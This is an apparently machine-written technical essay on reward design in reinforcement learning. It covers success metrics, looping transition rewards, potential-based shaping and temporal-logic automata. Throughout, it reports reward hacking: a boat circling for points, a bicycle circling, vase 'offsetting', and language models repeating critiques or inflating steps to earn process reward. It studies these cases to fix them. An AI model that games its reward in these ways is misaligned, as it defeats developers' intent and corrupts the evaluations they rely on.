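The gap is much larger for a poor policy. Gürtler and colleagues also published data in which half of the episodes come from the expert policy and half from a weak one, an early stage of training with random noise added to its actions. They list the figures for the expert half separately, so simple subtraction gives those for the weak half, to within a point or two:

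| Task | Expert, at some point | Expert, at the end | Weak, at some point | Weak, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated | 94% | 94% | 78% | 12% |
| Pushing, real | 98% | 92% | 46% | 10% |
| Lifting, simulated | 98% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Lifting, real | 86% | 68% | 46% | 12% |

On every task, the weak policy is at the goal at the end of roughly one episode in nine. In simulated lifting, however, it passes through the goal in 88% of episodes, only ten percentage points below the expert. This is close to the result of the noise calculation, although the weak policy had learned something, so its hits were not pure chance. A bad policy can therefore score nearly as well as a good one on success_once.

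Recent robot models have the same weakness. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) tests the π models, a family of general-purpose robot policies, both with episodes that stop at the first success and with episodes that always run to full length. The comparison shows that the policies sometimes reach a successful state and then undo it. When picking up an object, the original π0 model switched between grasping and letting go 4.6 times on average before it succeeded, and the later π0.5 model 2.7 times. Some of this switching is useful persistence after a failed grasp, but success_once scores a firm first grasp the same as a fifth attempt that happens to last long enough.

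Undoing a success matters most when a task has several steps. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, includes a task where the robot must bring a laptop's display into a certain range and then put a mouse on its pad. The robot completed the laptop step in 146 episodes. It pushed the display out of range again in 111 of these, and it got the mouse onto the pad in none of them. *HandsOn* notes that nothing marks a step as finished, so the policy has to infer this from its observations. A rule that rewards each step on first arrival would give all 146 episodes credit for the laptop step.

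### Success without the robot

A state can also hold before the agent acts. Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026), in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, tested policies for a simulated robot that had 15 seconds to put a box into a circle on a table. In 5 of their 200 scenes, the simulator registered success after about 0.3 seconds, while both arms were still. The box had started directly above the circle. Every policy succeeded in those five scenes, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

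That is a small number, but the policies succeeded so rarely that it affected their scores. When Kshirsagar and Rypkema excluded the five scenes, one policy's score fell from 5% to 2.6%, and several others fell from 2.5% to zero. They discard any success recorded in under a second and check the video of every remaining one.

Measuring success at the end would probably not have solved this problem, since a box that lands in the circle tends to stay there if nobody touches it. The evaluator has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent, or at least exclude episodes that start in or next to the target. But stopping the episode at 0.3 seconds does hide whether the policy would have knocked the box out again.

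In other cases the target condition is too weak. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the hand-written programs that decide whether a simulated robot has succeeded. In one task, the robot must shake a bottle, but the checker reports success once the bottle is 3 cm above the table, even if the robot never shakes it. The usual test of a checker can miss this fault. The RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, for example, includes a test scene only if a scripted expert passes the checker on it. This confirms that the checker accepts a correct performance, but not that it rejects an incorrect one. The bottle checker would pass this test, because an expert lifts the bottle before shaking it.

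A longer holding requirement would not fix the bottle task, because a robot could hold the bottle still in the air for as long as necessary. But the first-arrival rule makes the fault easier to exploit, since a single step at 3 cm is enough.

### When arrival is enough

The first-arrival rule is still the right one when the target condition stays true once achieved. One example is touching a strawberry, a task that Schroeder and colleagues set their robot. Another is solving a mathematics problem, which developers train language models to do with the same type of reward.

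Other states can end but usually last on their own. A closed drawer, for example, stays closed unless something pulls it. For such tasks, an evaluator can choose a target condition that is unlikely to hold for only a moment. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) describes tests in which a run ends as soon as a human judge sees success. But to succeed at putting one object on another, the robot has to leave the first object in a stable position and let go, so sweeping it across the right spot does not count.

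Shukla and colleagues build similar safeguards into their simulated household tasks. An object counts as placed only if it is within 15 cm of its goal, the gripper has released it, the arm is back near its resting position, and the robot is almost still. These requirements make success_once a much better measure than it would be if only position counted. They help less with picking, where the robot must also be almost still, with the object in its grip, but could drop it a second later. Shukla and colleagues are stricter when they select runs as training examples for other policies. They keep picking runs only if the robot never drops the object, and placing runs only if the object stays in the goal without rolling or falling out.

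Reaching the goal once can also be enough when another controller then takes over. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a robot picks up an object using separately trained skills for reaching, grasping and lifting. Each skill hands over to the next as soon as its own success condition holds. The three stages succeeded 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the time, or about 86% for the whole chain. Each rate was less than three percentage points away from the skill's rate on its own, so the handovers did little harm. The grasping skill did not need to learn to hold the object for long, because the lifting skill took over the grip immediately.

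This does not carry over to every chain of tasks. In one task from Shukla and colleagues, a robot tidies a house by moving five objects, and it starts the next subtask as soon as it first succeeds at the current one. The first object has to stay in place while the robot moves the other four, but no controller keeps it there. On this task and a table-setting task, the robot completed the whole sequence less often than the success rates of the separate subtasks would predict. Shukla and colleagues suspect either that the handovers between subtasks caused trouble or that the robot disturbed objects it had already placed, but they did not separate the two possible causes.

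Another practical argument for ending the episode on arrival is that it makes learning easier. The agent spends no training time on states where it has nothing left to do, and it has to learn only how to reach the target, not how to stay there. In the skill-composition experiments, training the three skills took about 195,000 steps in total, while a single policy for the whole task needed about 292,000 on average. The single policy had a higher final average success rate, at 91%, but one of its 15 training runs failed completely. These figures support dividing a task at points of success, but they do not compare stopping at success with carrying on.

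Recognising success is useful in itself for robots that follow a series of instructions. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studies systems in which one model writes short instructions and another carries them out. The system has to decide when to return control to the first model. A detector that ends each step on success worked well, even when it made a moderate number of errors. The choice of when to return control mattered little for short tasks, which need few or no changes of instruction.

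An agent that receives a single reward at the end, however, has to find out which of its many earlier actions led to it, which Tsao and colleagues call a difficult problem. They train a classifier to distinguish the situations and actions in successful episodes from those in unsuccessful ones, and give the agent an additional reward at every step for being in the first group. With this addition, a π0 model learned about twice as fast. They also prove that, in an environment without randomness, any policy that is optimal under the combined reward is also optimal under the original one. The original reward still determines which episodes count as successful, so the agent learns to arrive sooner, but it still isn't penalized for losing the state afterwards.

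An evaluator can easily test whether the simple rule is good enough for a task by letting episodes run to their full length and comparing success_once with success_at_end. For the expert policy in simulated pushing, Gürtler and colleagues found 95% on both, so stopping at the first success would have hidden no failures that these measures can detect. For lifting on the real robots, success_once was 87% and success_at_end was 66%, so a designer needs a rule that also credits holding, such as a minimum dwell time.

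## Paying for each crossing or each improvement

A program that applies the first-arrival rule has to record whether it has already given the reward. A simpler program only checks whether the target condition was false at the previous step and is true now. If so, it gives the agent a reward of 1, so the agent gets a reward every time it enters the target. This is a transition reward, because it depends on the move from one state to the next. A reward for each step that brings the agent closer to the target is also a transition reward.

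For the three traces of the cold store, the entry bonus over ten steps gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Value with γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 3.09 |

C, which alternates between warm and cold, now earns five times as much reward as B, which stays cold. After the first arrival, staying and leaving earn the same under the first-arrival rule, but the entry bonus makes leaving the target part of the optimal policy, because the agent has to let the store warm up before it can collect the bonus again.

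### Loops that pay

A loop is a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it began. If the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent can collect that sum each time it repeats the loop. With no discount and no time limit, the total grows without bound, so looping forever earns more than any finite reward for finishing the task.

When an agent can either repeat a rewarded loop or end the episode for a prize, the better choice depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the loop gives a reward of 1 every second step, starting now. Repeating it forever is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), which is 5.3 for γ = 0.9 and 50.3 for γ = 0.99. If the prize is 20 and available at once, the agent should take it when γ = 0.9 and loop when γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor to make the agent plan further ahead therefore also makes the loop more attractive. A time limit caps the gain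 from looping but doesn't remove it. In a 200-step episode without a discount, the best policy is to go round the loop about a hundred times and collect the prize just before the end.

If the electricity for each round of warming and cooling subtracted 0.4 from the reward of 1, the loop would still earn a net 0.6 per round. It would lose reward only if the electricity subtracted more than 1. The learning algorithm also has to find the loop, but a short loop near the start is often easier to find than a distant goal.

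### The vacuum cleaner, the bicycle and the boat

The textbook example is an imaginary vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its designer measures its performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up, so it can score highly by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Each repetition raises the score because cleaning adds to it and dumping subtracts nothing.

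A real agent did something similar. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to speed up learning. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of the first experiments. The agent received a reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and no penalty when it rode farther off. It ended up circling its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

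The bicycle is rewarded for the part of each circle that brings it closer to the goal and isn't penalised for the part that takes it farther away. If the reward were proportional to the metres of progress towards a distant goal, a lap with a radius of 30 metres would earn the reward for 60 metres of progress over about 188 metres of riding. This is about a third of the reward per metre for riding straight, but the bicycle can keep circling long after a straight ride would have ended at the goal.

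*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore, places the circle around the goal instead. A bicycle on a circle centred on the goal would not earn this reward, because it never gets closer to the goal. The essay also lists a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball. The robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. This behaviour closely matches trace C, with "the robot is touching the ball" as the target condition.

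The best-known case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each round so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

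The reappearing targets made the loop possible. If each target had given a reward only once, the agent could have collected just three rewards in the lagoon and would have had to move on to get more.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

An agent can also have a reason to leave the target after a single reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in a small grid world. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. Rescuing the vase from the belt earns the agent 50 points, and moving around carries no penalty. Each episode has 20 steps.

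Krakovna and colleagues also penalized the agent for side effects, meaning changes to its surroundings that the task does not require. At each step, the penalty depends on how far the current state deviates from a baseline. In one version, the baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode.

In that baseline the vase ends up broken, so an agent that rescues the vase receives a penalty at every later step while the vase stays intact. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward of 50, and then put the vase back, which Krakovna and colleagues call "offsetting". If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, keeping the vase safe leads to a total penalty of 15. Putting it back avoids most of that penalty, and the agent keeps the 50.

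On their scale, 1 is optimal and 0 means that the vase broke. An agent without any penalty scored 0.98. With the do-nothing baseline, several versions of the penalty scored 0 even at the best of the eight penalty weights tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 300. A smaller weight doesn't help because the agent loses no reward by moving, so even a tiny penalty makes it worthwhile to put the vase back. Some versions avoided the problem by penalising only irreversible changes, since the agent can undo taking a vase off the belt.

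A different baseline, which worked for every version of the penalty they tried, compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step only. The agent then receives any penalty for the rescue once, when it collects the reward, and no penalty afterwards for keeping the vase safe. To catch delayed effects, the comparison also runs both states forward with the agent inactive, so that putting a vase on the belt counts as breaking it. The task reward still rewards only the rescue, so only the penalty discourages the agent from putting the vase back.

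### Repeated steps in language models

These experiments are all from 2018 or earlier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews more recent cases in which models score highly by unintended means. Most involve cheating on tests, and the boat is the only agent in the review that circles for points. But some recent language models do repeat steps for reward.

Developers often give a language model a process reward, which credits intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and received a process reward based on their similarity to human critiques. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then added an instruction to check for repeated arguments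 before computing the similarity.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on such rewards frequently repeat early logical steps that are likely to earn partial credit. Its countermeasure is to deduct 0.3 from the score when a model reasons in circles without reaching the correct answer. The deduction is the same regardless of the number of repetitions, so it only works if the repetitions cannot add more than 0.3 to the score.

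A model can also divide one step into many. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls this "step inflation" and observed it when part of the reward depended on the fraction of correct steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 75%. If the model splits the three correct steps into nine, the solution scores 90% with the same mistake. Under another version of the reward, models instead put the whole solution into a single step, which scored one out of one.

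*WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) reports a related fault in a language model that operates websites. When the developers gave partial credit for text that resembled the correct action, the model kept producing the most common click in its prompts. Its average reward quickly reached about 0.6 and then became unstable.

In these four cases, the models repeat, divide or imitate a rewarded step. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, they do not undo a result to earn the reward again, so the cases are only partial evidence of repeated crossing. The repeated critiques come closest, because each one earns a reward without improving the judgement.

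One remedy is to replace the sum of future step rewards with their minimum, which an agent cannot raise by repeating a good step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work that identifies summing as a main cause of the problem and finds that using the minimum substantially reduces the exploitation.

Language models also write reward functions for other agents. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write shaping rewards for agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The two common faults were misunderstanding the program's interface and "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task. In a world with a gap in a lava barrier, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with the model's first attempt,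 although results varied widely between runs. In the smaller of two key-and-door worlds, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%.

Wang and colleagues then ran a short test of each reward function and gave the language model the results so it could revise its code. They flagged possible flooding when the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. After up to three revisions, the success rate was back at 99.7% in the smaller key-and-door world and reached 97.6% in the larger one, compared with 2.3% without shaping. Telling the model about the common faults, without giving it test results, produced much of this improvement. Shaping can therefore make a nearly unlearnable task learnable, which is why designers keep using it.

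### Charging for the way back

The standard fix is to subtract as much reward when the agent moves away from the target as it received for moving closer. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a line of four positions, followed by the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which gives 100. The designer adds 3 to the reward for every move forward between the four positions.

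| | Move forward | Move back | Loop of both | Direct ride to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 for each move forward | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| 3 forward, −3 back | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

A bicycle that shuttles between two positions gains 1 per round with the one-sided bonus. After 107 rounds, its total reward exceeds that of the direct ride, and it can continue. With the two-sided bonus, the shaping rewards cancel, so the bicycle loses 2 per round, as it did without shaping.

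Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general rule, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that might estimate how good the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On a trace with states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards over T moves is

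[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁).

The sum telescopes: every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and last remain. If the trace is infinite, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₁). The agent cannot affect this amount, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same. (A homeostatic reward, which pays for bringing a quantity closer to a set point, also telescopes.)

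For the cold store, let Φ be 1 when the store is cold and 0 when it is warm, with γ = 0.9. The added reward is then 0.9 for getting cold, −1 for getting warm, and −0.1 for each step of staying cold. In trace C, the agent gets 0.9 for each entry and a penalty of 1 for the exit one step later, which the discount reduces to 0.9, so the two cancel. In trace B, the agent gets 0.9 for its only entry and then a penalty of 0.1 at every step forever. The discounted sum of those penalties is also 0.9, so the added rewards total zero on both traces.

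Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, because any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. Wiewiora (2011) showed that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without them that starts with correspondingly different estimates of how good its actions are.

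*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies language-model-style networks that learn during an interaction, states two of the guarantee's conditions: the shaping must use the same discount factor as the agent's total reward, and the potential must be zero when the episode has ended. If a designer forgets the discount and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is a small extra reward for each step in a state with high potential. For the cold store, this extra reward happens to favour staying cold, but for the bicycle it could favour lingering near the goal.

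The second condition matters because a nonzero final potential rewards the agent for where it ends up. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) deliberately breaks this condition. It trains language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as building a clean database from six months of messy retail records. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with the correct intermediate results and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. Φ rises as the agent completes parts of the task and falls if it destroys finished work. The agent's reward is a quarter of each change in Φ, plus 1 if it submits work that passes the final check.

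Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to 0.25 times the final Φ, so an agent that breaks and repairs the same table ten times earns no more than one that builds it once. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential because their training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if all eight earn zero. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups (0.95⁸). With the progress reward, the attempts that got further score higher. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so a failed attempt never outscores a successful one. On a set of hard computing and mathematics tasks, their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of tasks within five attempts, 65% more than before training. The improvement reflects the new training tasks as well as the reward.

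### What the repair leaves in place

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original objective, including bad ones, so it doesn't give an agent a reason to keep the store cold if the agent had none before. If the original objective gives a reward of 1 on first arrival, B still ranks last of the three traces, because the store starts warm and the shaping therefore adds zero to each trace's value. If the original objective rewards each entry, C still collects all its bonuses.

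Whether a potential could have stopped the boat from looping depends on which reward is the original one. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. If a designer had added those points to a reward for finishing the race, replacing them with a potential would have removed the loop. But OpenAI's agent trained on the game's own score, so the points were the whole objective. No potential added to that score could have made finishing the race optimal, so the designer would have had to change the score itself.

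Giving a bonus only once per episode also removes the loop, provided the program records which bonuses it has given. The bonus still rewards first arrival, however. Wang and colleagues note that it can change which course of events the agent prefers, and the agent may take extra steps to collect it.

### A milestone paid as if it were the goal

A loop can be as short as one step, if the agent stays where it is and keeps earning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study how this happens when a reward function treats a milestone as valuable in itself. Their example has three states:

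- The common state pays 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The milestone pays −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal.
- The goal pays a large amount M, and then the agent returns to the common state.

The objective is the average reward per step over the long run. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the milestone and one at the goal. Its average reward per step is (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97.

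Suppose the designer's reward function wrongly gives 5 for the milestone, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under this function, staying at the milestone gives 5 per step, while the full cycle gives only 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays at the milestone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Increasing the reward for the goal doesn't necessarily help, because the agent can get it only about once every hundred steps.

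Even a small error can cause this failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the reward function mixes in any fixed share of a state's value (the reward the agent can expect from then on), the same failure occurs once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a milestone is easy to revisit or stay in.

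Such a mixture can arise even if nobody decides to reward the milestone. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. A person may prefer the stretch that ends at the milestone because it leads to the goal, but the learning method assumes that the person likes the milestone itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves in this way, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant.

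In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, which earned reward from the learned function but no points in the game. A hypothetical example outside games is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. It could earn more by prompting repeated short abstentions than by building up to the longer ones that would cure the patient and end the therapy.

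The same values do no harm when used as a potential Φ. Klassen suggests choosing a Φ that approximates the optimal value function, because this makes learning easier. In the three-state example, the agent would gain extra reward for reaching the milestone and none for staying there, and it would lose the same amount over the rest of the cycle. The added rewards average zero in the long run, so staying at the milestone is worth −1 per step and the full cycle is worth 0.97.

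## Paying for time spent in the state

If the original objective gives the agent no reason to stay in the target, shaping does not add one, so the designer has to change the objective itself. The simplest way is to give a reward of 1 for every step in which the target condition holds and 0 for every other step. For the three traces of the cold store, where A is cold once, B is cold from step 6 on and C alternates, the totals are:

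| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, γ = 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten steps, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.42 | 3.09 |
| Endless trace, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.90 | 4.74 |
| Endless trace, γ = 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.22 |

An agent in the target state now loses reward by leaving it. Reaching the target by chance also earns little. Over 50 steps with no discount, a system that is in the target a tenth of the time because of noise earns about 5, while one that reaches it at step 8 and stays earns 43.

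But the rule counts cold steps whether or not they are consecutive. Over ten steps without a discount, B and C tie. With γ = 0.9, C is ahead because its cold steps come earlier. If the traces continue, B overtakes C at step 15, because B is cold twice as often as C from step 6 on.

With discount factor γ, a stay in the state that begins at step T and never ends is worth γ^(T−1)/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, the first seven steps account for just over half of the total value. Being cold for only those seven steps is worth 5.2, while being cold from step 8 onwards is worth 4.8. When γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps account for about half.

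The horizon and the discount factor γ determine whether an agent prefers a state that starts late but lasts over one that starts early but comes and goes. For the infinite traces B and C, the preference switches at γ ≈ 0.857. A designer who picks a lower γ to speed up learning would get an agent that prefers the store where the state comes and goes.

### Average reward

The average reward is the total over the first N steps divided by N, as N grows without limit. It is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Delay doesn't affect it, so B would still average 1 even if it didn't get cold until step one million.

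Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue that average reward suits tasks without a natural end, such as controlling an industrial process. A discount factor close to 1 can give the same optimal policy, but how close it must be depends on features of the environment that the learner doesn't know. Most discounted algorithms also become less stable as the factor approaches 1.

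The average can also be 1 for a store that stays warm for its first year and spoils all the food, or for one that keeps failing, if the failures become rare enough. Kazemi and colleagues give an example that also works for the cold store. The controller keeps the store cold for one step, then two, then three, and so on, letting it warm up for one step after each cold period. After 1,000 cold periods, the store has been warm for only 0.2% of all steps, and the average tends to 1. But the store never becomes cold for good, so the trace violates FG p.

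The average also doesn't separate how often the target condition holds from how likely the agent is to meet its goal. For the recurrence goal GF p, *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to succeed every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of never succeeding and otherwise succeeds at every step. The first policy is better for this goal, but it averages 0.1 and the second averages 0.5.

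### An automaton for "cold for good"

A designer who wants the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula can derive the reward from the formula. The usual method is to translate the formula into an automaton, run the automaton alongside the environment, and reward the agent when the automaton takes certain transitions.

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the truth value of p at each step and changes state by fixed rules. In a Büchi automaton, some transitions are marked as accepting. The automaton accepts an endless trace if it can take accepting transitions infinitely often.

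For FG p, two working states and a dead end are enough:

- Waiting: the automaton stays here whether or not p holds. At any step it may also move to Committed.
- Committed: the automaton stays here as long as p holds, and every such step is an accepting transition. If p fails, it moves to Dead.
- Dead: the automaton stays here forever and takes no more accepting transitions.

The move from Waiting to Committed is optional and represents a guess that p will hold from now on. During training, the agent makes this guess by taking an extra action, "commit", which changes the automaton's state but not the store. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) describes a method that uses the same device and discards a trace if the guess turns out to be wrong.

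On trace B, an agent that commits at step 6 gets an accepting transition at every later step. If it commits at step 4, the automaton moves immediately to Dead because the store is still warm. On trace C, committing at step 2 gives one accepting transition, and the automaton is in Dead from step 3. Trace A also allows only one accepting transition, at step 3.

No Büchi automaton can recognise FG p without guessing. Suppose one could, and it reads a trace on which the store is always cold. It must take an accepting transition at some point. If we insert one warm step after that transition and continue with cold steps, the automaton must reach another accepting transition, because a trace that stays cold from then on satisfies FG p. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many accepting transitions, so the automaton accepts it. But the store warms up infinitely often on this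 trace, so the trace violates FG p.

The agent chooses its actions based on both the store and the automaton. The automaton serves as its memory, recording, for instance, whether the agent has committed. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) restates a known result that the agent needs no other memory to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

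The method also works for formulas with several parts. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) gives an automaton for "eventually always a, and never c". If c means that the food has frozen, the designer only has to add a move to Dead whenever c holds.

### Rewarding the accepting transitions

The obvious reward is 1 for each accepting transition. Over ten steps with γ = 0.9 and well-timed commitments, A earns 0.81, B earns 2.42 and C earns 0.90. B now scores highest even on the short trace, because C can earn nothing after its first lapse.

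Like the first-arrival rule, though, this reward can favor speed over reliability. A policy that keeps the store cold from step 2 on in 60% of runs, and never gets it cold in the others, earns 5.4 on average. One that keeps the store cold from step 8 on in every run earns only 4.8, although it satisfies FG p with certainty. Average reward would rank the two policies correctly for this automaton, but for a recurrence goal it would run into the problem with frequencies.

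Hahn and colleagues found another fault in a method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014. That method uses a different type of automaton, whose acceptance condition can consist of several alternatives, and rewards only one alternative at a time. In Hahn and colleagues' counterexample, an agent moves between four squares and should settle forever in either of two good squares without ever entering a forbidden one. In one version, the first move leads to each good square with probability ½, so an agent that then stays where it lands is certain to succeed.

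If only settling in the first good square earns reward, an agent that lands in the second moves on. That move leads back to the start or into the forbidden square, again with probability ½ each. The agent therefore succeeds only two thirds of the time. Rewarding only the second square has the same effect, with the roles of the two squares swapped.

The repair by Hahn and colleagues, published in 2019, replaces the fixed reward with a random one. At each accepting transition, with a small probability 1 − ζ, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. Otherwise the run continues without a reward. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) describes implementing this by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition.

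After k accepting transitions, the agent has received its reward with probability 1 − ζ^k. If ζ = 0.99, this probability is 1% for A and C, which each have one accepting transition. B has infinitely many, so the agent is certain to receive the reward. There is no discount, so starting late doesn't reduce the expected reward. The frequency of accepting transitions doesn't matter either, since one every ten steps also leads to the reward eventually.

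The run ends with the reward, as it often does under the first-arrival rule, but a brief visit to the target now earns almost nothing.

Hahn and colleagues prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises the probability of the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Some runs collect the reward even though their accepting transitions would eventually have stopped. If runs average at most f accepting transitions before settling into their final pattern, this error adds at most (1 − ζ)f to the probability of the reward. With f = 20, the error is at most 0.2 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.02 for ζ = 0.999. If the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.95 and the next best with 0.90, ζ = 0.999 is safe but ζ = 0.99 may not be.

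A designer usually knows neither f nor the gap between the two best policies. When some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ works in theory but may not in practice, as one of their experiments shows. The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but leads to a part of the environment without any. The second has none but leads to a part where they continue forever. With low values of ζ, the agent almost always collected the reward on either chain. After 20,000 training episodes of 80 steps each, it rated the chains as equally good and satisfied the goal only half the time. With ζ closer to 1, it chose the second chain and always succeeded.

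A high ζ slows learning, because with ζ = 0.99 the agent needs an average of 100 accepting transitions to get one reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the rare large reward with more frequent ones, which turns the objective into a discounted sum with a "biased" discount.

To see how such a discount can reproduce the lottery, give the agent 1 − ζ at every accepting transition and discount later rewards by ζ only when one occurs. After k of them the total is

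(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζ^(k−1)) = 1 − ζ^k,

which equals the probability of winning the lottery. The steps in between are free, so the agent has no reason to hurry at the expense of reliability.

### What rewards cannot express

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no single discounted reward can replace even the formula F p in every environment with the same states and actions. The designer has to choose the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, which specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The result also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, and the same argument works for G p.

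Their proof relies on the same preference for speed. Suppose one action reaches the target immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while another is certain to reach it after a delay. With a first-arrival reward and γ = 0.99, the risky action has the higher expected return if the delay is longer than ten steps. With γ = 0.9999, this threshold rises to 1,053 steps, but the designer cannot rule out an environment with a longer delay.

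An average reward works for both formulas if the program that assigns it has memory. For F p, the program gives 0 until the first visit to the target and 1 from then on. For G p, it gives 1 until the first failure and 0 from then on. The expected average reward then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Researchers call such a program a reward machine.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why the reward needs memory, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that never visits the station has the same long-run average reward as one that visits once and then stays away. A reward machine can reward the two cars differently because it tracks whether a car has visited the station zero times, once or more than once.

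Recurrence (GF p) is harder to express through average reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose only input is the truth value of p can do it in every environment. A policy can satisfy GF p with arbitrarily rare visits to the target, so its average reward may be lower than that of a policy that sometimes fails to reach the target but stays there when it does. They leave open whether a machine that also takes the environment's states as input would do better.

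*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it would. Its machine identifies loops that contain an accepting state and gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step once it has committed to such a loop. An agent that visits the target every ten steps can then average 1 per step instead of 0.1.

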